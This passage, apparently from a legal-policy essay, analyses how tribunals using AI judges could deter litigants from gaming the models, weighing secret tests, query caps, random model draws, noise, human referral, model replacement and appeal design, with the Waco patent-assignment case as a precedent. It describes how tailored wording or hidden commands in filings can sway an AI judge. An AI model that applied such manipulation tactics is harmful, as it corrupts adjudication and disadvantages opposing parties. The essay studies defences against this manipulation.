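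A US agency that adopts a binding general rule usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that if officials follow a model's output closely enough, a court might treat the model as such a rule, and the agency might have to disclose more about how the model works.

### Secret tests and limited queries

A tribunal can publish its criteria but keep its test of the model secret, much as an exam board publishes the syllabus but not the questions. It could commission 500 invented disputes, have experts agree on the right results, and pay lawyers to write the filings with the model's habits in mind. The score would then reflect some adaptation by litigants, which a test on past cases wouldn't. The tribunal could publish the score but keep the disputes private so that the model's developer couldn't train on them. Nobody would lose a case because of undisclosed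 evidence, since the test decides no real disputes. The tribunal would have to keep commissioning new filings, because a fixed model would give much the same results on the old ones even as parties found new tricks.

A secret test can detect gaming but can't prevent it. Limiting queries would make gaming harder. If each redraft had a 2% chance of winning, cutting the homeowner from 20 independent redrafts to 3 would lower her chance of finding a winning version from 33% to 6%. If each had a 15% chance, the same cut would lower it from 96% to 39%. A cap thus helps most, proportionally, when the model is already fairly robust. The operator could also require a case number for each query, keep logs and return a short forecast instead of a full decision.

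Banning all queries would do some harm, because private runs also lead parties to drop hopeless claims and find missing evidence. Allowing each side of a filed case three free runs would preserve much of that benefit, and would help the homeowner more than a company that already has a substitute model. Independent researchers would need far more runs to look for errors and bias. The tribunal could give them access on condition that they report any weakness privately before publishing it.

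A cap works only to the extent that the tribunal controls access to the model. If parties can buy access to the same model elsewhere, they will probe it there. If they can't, a frequent litigant can still experiment on live cases, but an operator that compared filings across cases could detect this. In the debt collector's experiment, for example, half of 780 nearly identical claims would contain the same odd sentence.

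## Whether randomising decisions would help

Secrecy stops working once parties discover how a model behaves. Randomness can still work, because even a party who knows everything about a tribunal's models can't know the result of a future draw. A tribunal could let one model's answers vary from run to run, pick one of several models at random for each case, or send a random share of cases to a human judge. It could also replace its model on a schedule, which needn't involve chance but has a similar aim, since a trick that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

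A court that picks the AI model at random has to do so after the parties file. If a homeowner with cracked tiles learns beforehand which model will read her claim, she can write for that model.

### Variation in one model's answers

Language models already give varying answers to the same case, but this does little to deter gaming. Suppose the homeowner wins in 40% of runs with her ordinary statement and in 60% when she calls the tiler's message "informal". The variation makes the trick harder to discover, but once she finds it, using the word still raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

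To make tricks less valuable, the tribunal would have to make its results depend less on what parties file. Suppose a win is worth 2, and a trick costing 1 turns a certain loss into a certain win. If the tribunal decided a fifth of its cases by tossing a coin, the trick would still raise the party's chance of winning from 10% to 90%, which is worth 1.6. The tribunal would have to toss a coin in half of its cases to eliminate the trick's net gain. If its model was 90% accurate, it would then reach the right result in only 70% of cases, and good evidence would be worth half as much.

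Randomising works better when the tribunal sets the odds to deter gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that is easy to adapt to litigation. Half of all claims are sound and half are unsound, a win is worth 1, and making an unsound claim look sound costs 0.5. If the tribunal accepts every claim that looks sound, every unsound claimant pays the 0.5 and wins, so the tribunal is right half the time. No rule without randomness does better. Suppose instead that the tribunal accepts every claim that looks sound and a random half of those that look unsound. Disguising an unsound claim then raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, no more than the disguise costs, so nobody bothers. The tribunal is right about all of the sound claims and half of the unsound ones, or 75% overall.

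More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the chance of winning with features *x*, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) the cost of changing *x* to *x*′. Nobody has a reason to change anything if

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *c*(*x*, *x*′)

for every possible change. Braverman and Garg score a rule by its accuracy minus what deserving people spend on adapting. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, they prove that some rule of this kind achieves the best possible score.

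They also assume that each person has only one relevant feature, that changing it doesn't affect the merits, and that people know the odds but not the result of their own draw. The tribunal must also stick to the odds it announced. This is hard because once everyone has filed honestly, the tribunal can tell which claims are unsound and would be more accurate if it rejected them all. But if parties expect it to do that, they will go back to disguising their claims. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation to abandon the announced odds. Software that makes the draw automatically would help the tribunal keep to them.

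A court would have more trouble with the rule itself, which deliberately lets half of the visibly unsound claims win. The rule also works well only if gaming is expensive. If disguising a claim costs 0.1 instead of 0.5, the tribunal has to accept 90% of the visibly unsound claims, and its accuracy falls to 55%. A party can reword a filing for less than 0.1.

### Blurring what the model reads

Braverman and Garg get the same 75% from a fixed rule by adding noise to the features the decision-maker sees. In their example, a student can raise her expected exam score by cramming, but she can't control her luck on the day, so cramming is less certain to get her the score she needs. They think an institution would find it easier to commit to seeing less than to ignore something it has already seen.

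Noise can also make a rule fairer. In another of the paper's examples, two groups are equally deserving, but gaming is somewhat harder for one than for the other. The most accurate fixed threshold serves the smaller group worse, whether gaming is harder or easier for that group, because the threshold mostly suits the larger group. With enough noise, neither group has a reason to game and the rule is equally accurate for both. Depending on how hard gaming is for each group, the noisy rule can also be more accurate overall.

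One untested way to add noise to an AI judge's decisions would be to have a second model reword both sides' filings before the judge model reads them. The rewording might remove the word "informal", but it should keep the date on which the homeowner first used the heating. The noise would then mainly affect style rather than evidence. However, the second model could drop a qualification that mattered, and parties might start tailoring their filings to that model instead.

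### A draw among different models

Suppose a tribunal has three models, and a party that would otherwise lose can use a trick that works on only one of them. The trick costs 1 and a win is worth 2. If the tribunal always uses the vulnerable model, the party gains 1 by using the trick. If the tribunal draws one of the three at random after the party files, the trick works a third of the time, so its expected return is 2/3, which is less than its cost.

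| Models the trick works on | Expected return | Profit if the trick costs 1 | Profit if it costs 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| Two of three | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| All three | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

A trick that works on all three models is as profitable with the draw as without it. A cheap trick is profitable even if it works on only one model, although the draw limits its success to a third of cases. A party could also find a different trick for each model and put all three in the same filing. If each trick cost 1, the three together would cost more than a win is worth, but at 0.2 each they would cost only 0.6.

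The draw has an important advantage over tossing a coin because it mainly reduces the usefulness of tactics that work on one model and not on others. Proof of the date the homeowner used the heating should succeed with any competent model, so a draw among competent models hardly reduces its value.

Suttle and Lillis's experiment suggests that choosing the judge at random would weaken some tactics. Making more points was associated with winning before one judge and losing before another, so advocates would gain little from it if either judge were equally likely to be chosen. But GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest advocate whichever model was judging, and random selection would leave most of that advantage in place. Before relying on random selection, a tribunal would need to test how often a tactic developed on one of its models works on the others.

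If the models aren't equally good, the draw also sends some cases to weaker ones. If the three models are 90%, 86% and 84% accurate without gaming, an equal draw lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.7%. Suppose that gaming would flip the same share of the best model's right and wrong decisions. If the draw stopped gaming completely, it would be more accurate than the best model alone once that share exceeded about 4%. If parties kept using an easy trick that works only on the best model, the share would have to exceed about 6%.

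This loss is consistent with Geary and Gouk (2025). *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* proves that the best random rule never does worse than the best fixed one. A random rule can put all of its weight on one model, so "always use the 90% model" counts as a random rule, and the best random rule must be at least as good. The proof gives no reason to prefer an equal draw among the models a tribunal has. To find the best odds, the tribunal would have to know how parties would respond to each possible set of odds.

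In Geary and Gouk's model, the decision-maker draws a new rule for every decision, and people know how likely each rule is but not which one they will face. A given change takes everyone the same effort, which the decision-maker usually knows, and people adapt in whatever way benefits them most on average after accounting for that effort. Geary and Gouk allow any number of features, unlike Braverman and Garg. They find that learning a good random rule takes about as much data as learning a fixed one.

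Geary and Gouk give two conditions under which the best random rule is strictly better than the best fixed rule. The best fixed rule must still make mistakes, and there must be at least two equally good fixed rules that nobody can game perfectly at the same time. They think this is realistic when several features carry the same information. For example, one model might judge the tiler's care by his damp readings and another by his receipts for materials, so he would have to fake both.

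But Geary and Gouk's proof of strict improvement assumes that a rule makes fewer mistakes when people adapt to it imperfectly. This is true if only undeserving people need to adapt. It was not true of the tribunal that raised its bar to 80, where sound claimants also had to improve their scores and lost if they aimed at the wrong bar. Strict improvement is therefore less certain when honest parties have to adapt too. The paper is also purely theoretical, and Geary and Gouk acknowledge that regulations may prevent some institutions from using random rules.

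A tribunal could get much of the benefit without randomising by running all three models on every case and following the majority. A trick that works on one model would then fail if the other two rejected the claim. If the models' mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Real models share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The only obvious drawback is that each case would need two more model runs.

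### Sending some cases to a person

Random referral to a human judge does little on its own to deter a trick. If a trick costs 1, returns 2 when it succeeds, and works on the model but not on people, referring 10% of cases lowers its expected return only to 1.8. The tribunal would have to refer half of its cases to eliminate the profit.

Referral deters more if the judge can punish what she finds. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes how authorities can check a random sample and raise the penalty to make up for what they don't check. With 10% of cases referred, a penalty above 8, or four times the value of a win, would make the trick unprofitable if the judge always recognised it. A court might impose that for a forged certificate or a hidden command, but it has no grounds to fine the homeowner for calling a message "informal".

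Referral may be more useful for finding out what parties are doing, much like Engstrom and Ho's reserve of human-decided cases. Scholars have proposed lotteries elsewhere in the US legal system partly for this reason. In *The lottery docket*, Epps and Ortman propose that the Supreme Court hear some randomly chosen appeals court judgments, because a court that picks its own cases learns too little about how the law works in ordinary ones. Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2024) argue that a lottery for criminal trials would "audit" how police investigate and how prosecutors charge. An AI tribunal could similarly audit randomly chosen undefended debt claims, where no opponent will point out a trick.

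### Replacing the model

Replacing the model on a schedule limits how long a trick remains useful. The debt collector that needed eight weeks to test one sentence on live cases would have about 18 weeks to profit from it if the tribunal replaced its model every six months, and almost no time if it did so every two months. But a company that can buy access to the new model on its first day can test sentences without waiting for live cases.

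Replacing the model also helps little if the new one shares the old one's weaknesses, which is likely when it is an update from the same developer. The tribunal has to test each new model for accuracy and for vulnerability to known tricks. A strict schedule might force the tribunal to replace a model that works well with one that is different but no better.

If a tribunal announces when it will switch to a new AI model, parties can choose which model decides their claims. A company could file early if its tricks work on the current model, or wait if it expects a better result from the next. The tribunal could instead switch on an undisclosed date and use the new model for claims already awaiting a decision. Parties would then write their filings without knowing which model would decide their claims, as they would if the tribunal assigned models at random.

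### The draw in Waco

A human court has already replaced predictable assignment to a judge with a random draw. Patent owners had been filing in Waco because Judge Alan Albright was certain to hear their cases. By July 2022 nearly a quarter of all US patent litigation was pending before him, according to Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Spreads Patent Case Duties, Curbing Judge Albright* (2022). On 25 July the chief judge of the Western District of Texas, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random among 12 judges, including Albright.

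*The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, compares the seven months from August 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Patent filings in Waco fell from 540 to 403, and Judge Albright's share of them fell from 97% to 49%. An equal draw would have given him about 8%. He also received new cases related to ones he already had, including 18 suits that one plaintiff, Cedar Lane Technologies, filed in October. Goodwin notes that related cases don't fully explain his share. His share fell to 14% in March 2023 (5 of 37 new cases).

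High-volume plaintiffs were still more likely than others to get Albright after the order. The litigation data company Lex Machina found that they got him in 67% of the patent cases they filed in the district in the rest of 2022. Its totals imply that everyone else got him in about 32%. Before the order, the figures were 99% and about 91%. High-volume plaintiffs were probably more likely to have a related case pending. An AI tribunal that sent related claims to the same model would give large companies a similar way to avoid random assignment.

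It is less clear how far the order reduced filings. Goodwin's figures for August to March allow a comparison with other courts:

| Patent cases filed | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western District of Texas | 635 | 440 | −31% |
| Delaware | 565 | 366 | −35% |
| Eastern District of Texas | 272 | 305 | +12% |
| All US districts | 2,553 | 2,296 | −10% |

Outside the Western District of Texas, filings fell by only 3%, which suggests that the order discouraged some plaintiffs. But filings fell even more in Delaware, which the order did not affect. Goodwin links part of the national decline to fewer suits by companies that own patents but don't make products. The Senate Judiciary Committee had also criticised Albright's court, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had ruled against it. Thompson Coburn's *Western District of Texas Finally Spurred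 to Action* (2022) suggests that the criticism and rulings prompted the order. They might have made Waco less attractive to plaintiffs even without it.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Sees Patent Filings Plummet After Albright Dethroned* (2022) reported a drop in filings of nearly a fifth in the first weeks, but RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* describes a rebound that left the decline smaller than many had expected. In December the district was still the busiest in the country for patent suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* (2022). Plaintiffs may have thought a roughly even chance of getting Albright was good enough.

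Random assignment made it harder to choose a judge. The filing counts can't show whether lawyers also stopped tailoring their writing to Albright, and that tailoring would be the closer parallel to wording a filing to game an AI judge.

### Like cases and unlike results

The main objection to randomising decisions is that courts should decide like cases alike. Two homeowners with the same cracked floor and the same evidence could get opposite results because they were randomly assigned different models. Braverman and Garg themselves mention that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

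Samaha points out that courts already accept a form of randomisation, even though American judges treat deciding a case by coin flip as serious misconduct and have punished colleagues for it. Most courts assign cases to judges by lot, and because judges differ in competence and ideology, the lot effectively decides some of those cases.

He argues that a flat ban on deciding cases by coin flip is probably the best rule for fallible judges who need the public's confidence. He finds it acceptable to assign cases to judges at random because this gives litigants an equal chance at the best judges, who are scarce. Random assignment also respects the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, and it lets researchers study what influences judges' decisions.

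The argument from scarcity doesn't apply to AI judges, because a tribunal can run its best model in every case. A homeowner who lost before the 84% model could reasonably ask why she didn't get the 90% one. The tribunal would have to show that the random draw prevents enough gaming to make up for sometimes using a weaker model. The appointments argument has no obvious equivalent for AI judges either, unless a legislature or the parties had approved the set of models.

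The research argument is stronger for AI judges than for human ones. If cases are assigned at random and filings that contain the word "informal" do unusually well before one model but not the others, the model is probably the cause. The tribunal could then rerun the same filings without the word and try to correct the model.

Samaha also cites the legal scholar John Coons, who suggested that random assignment, unlike a random verdict, preserves "the opportunity to persuade a rational arbiter". On this view, choosing a model at random is easier to defend than tossing a coin or accepting half of the claims that look unsound. The losing party still gets a decision based on her arguments, with reasons she can challenge. But if she can run the other two models herself, she may discover that both would have ruled for her. Litigants before human judges may suspect that other judges would have ruled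 for them, but they usually can't check.

The parties also need to trust the draw. *Constitutional Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2024) cites the concern that assignment without neutral rules may conceal an attempt to influence the result. Samaha mentions an American court where an official who took bribes apparently corrupted the random assignment system. A tribunal could reduce suspicion by choosing the model with random numbers that a public source publishes after the filing deadline. Anyone could then check which model it should have drawn.

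### Appeals and second draws

An appeal can undo the protection if it gives the losing party another random draw. In the three-model example, the trick has a one-in-three chance of success. If the party can appeal once to a fresh draw at no extra cost, her chance of winning at least once rises to 5/9. Her expected return rises to 1.11, so a trick that costs 1 is profitable again. Excluding the model that has already heard the case, which seems fairer, raises her chance further to 2/3 and the return to 1.33.

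These figures assume that only she appeals. If the loser always appeals and the second decision is final, only the second draw counts, so her chance returns to one in three and the trick is no longer worth using. But the tiler may not be able to afford an appeal, or may not realise that he lost because of a trick.

In a draft of his article, Samaha (2008) observes that American appeals can eventually reach a court whose judges are not randomly selected, such as a supreme court where all the members sit together. An AI tribunal could likewise send appeals to a human panel or to all its models for a majority vote. Either should defeat a trick that works on only one model.

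Parties might also refile a claim to get a second draw. Courts don't normally let anyone bring the same claim again after deciding it, but a party who learned before the decision that she had drawn an unfavourable model might withdraw and refile. The tribunal can prevent this by keeping the draw secret until it issues the decision, or by sending a refiled claim to the original model.

A company with thousands of claims gets a new random draw with each one, without breaking any rule. If the debt collector has a sentence that works on one model in three, it can add the sentence to 5,000 claims for almost nothing and expect to win about a third of those it would otherwise have lost. The homeowner gets only one draw, so she has to risk the whole cost of her trick on it.
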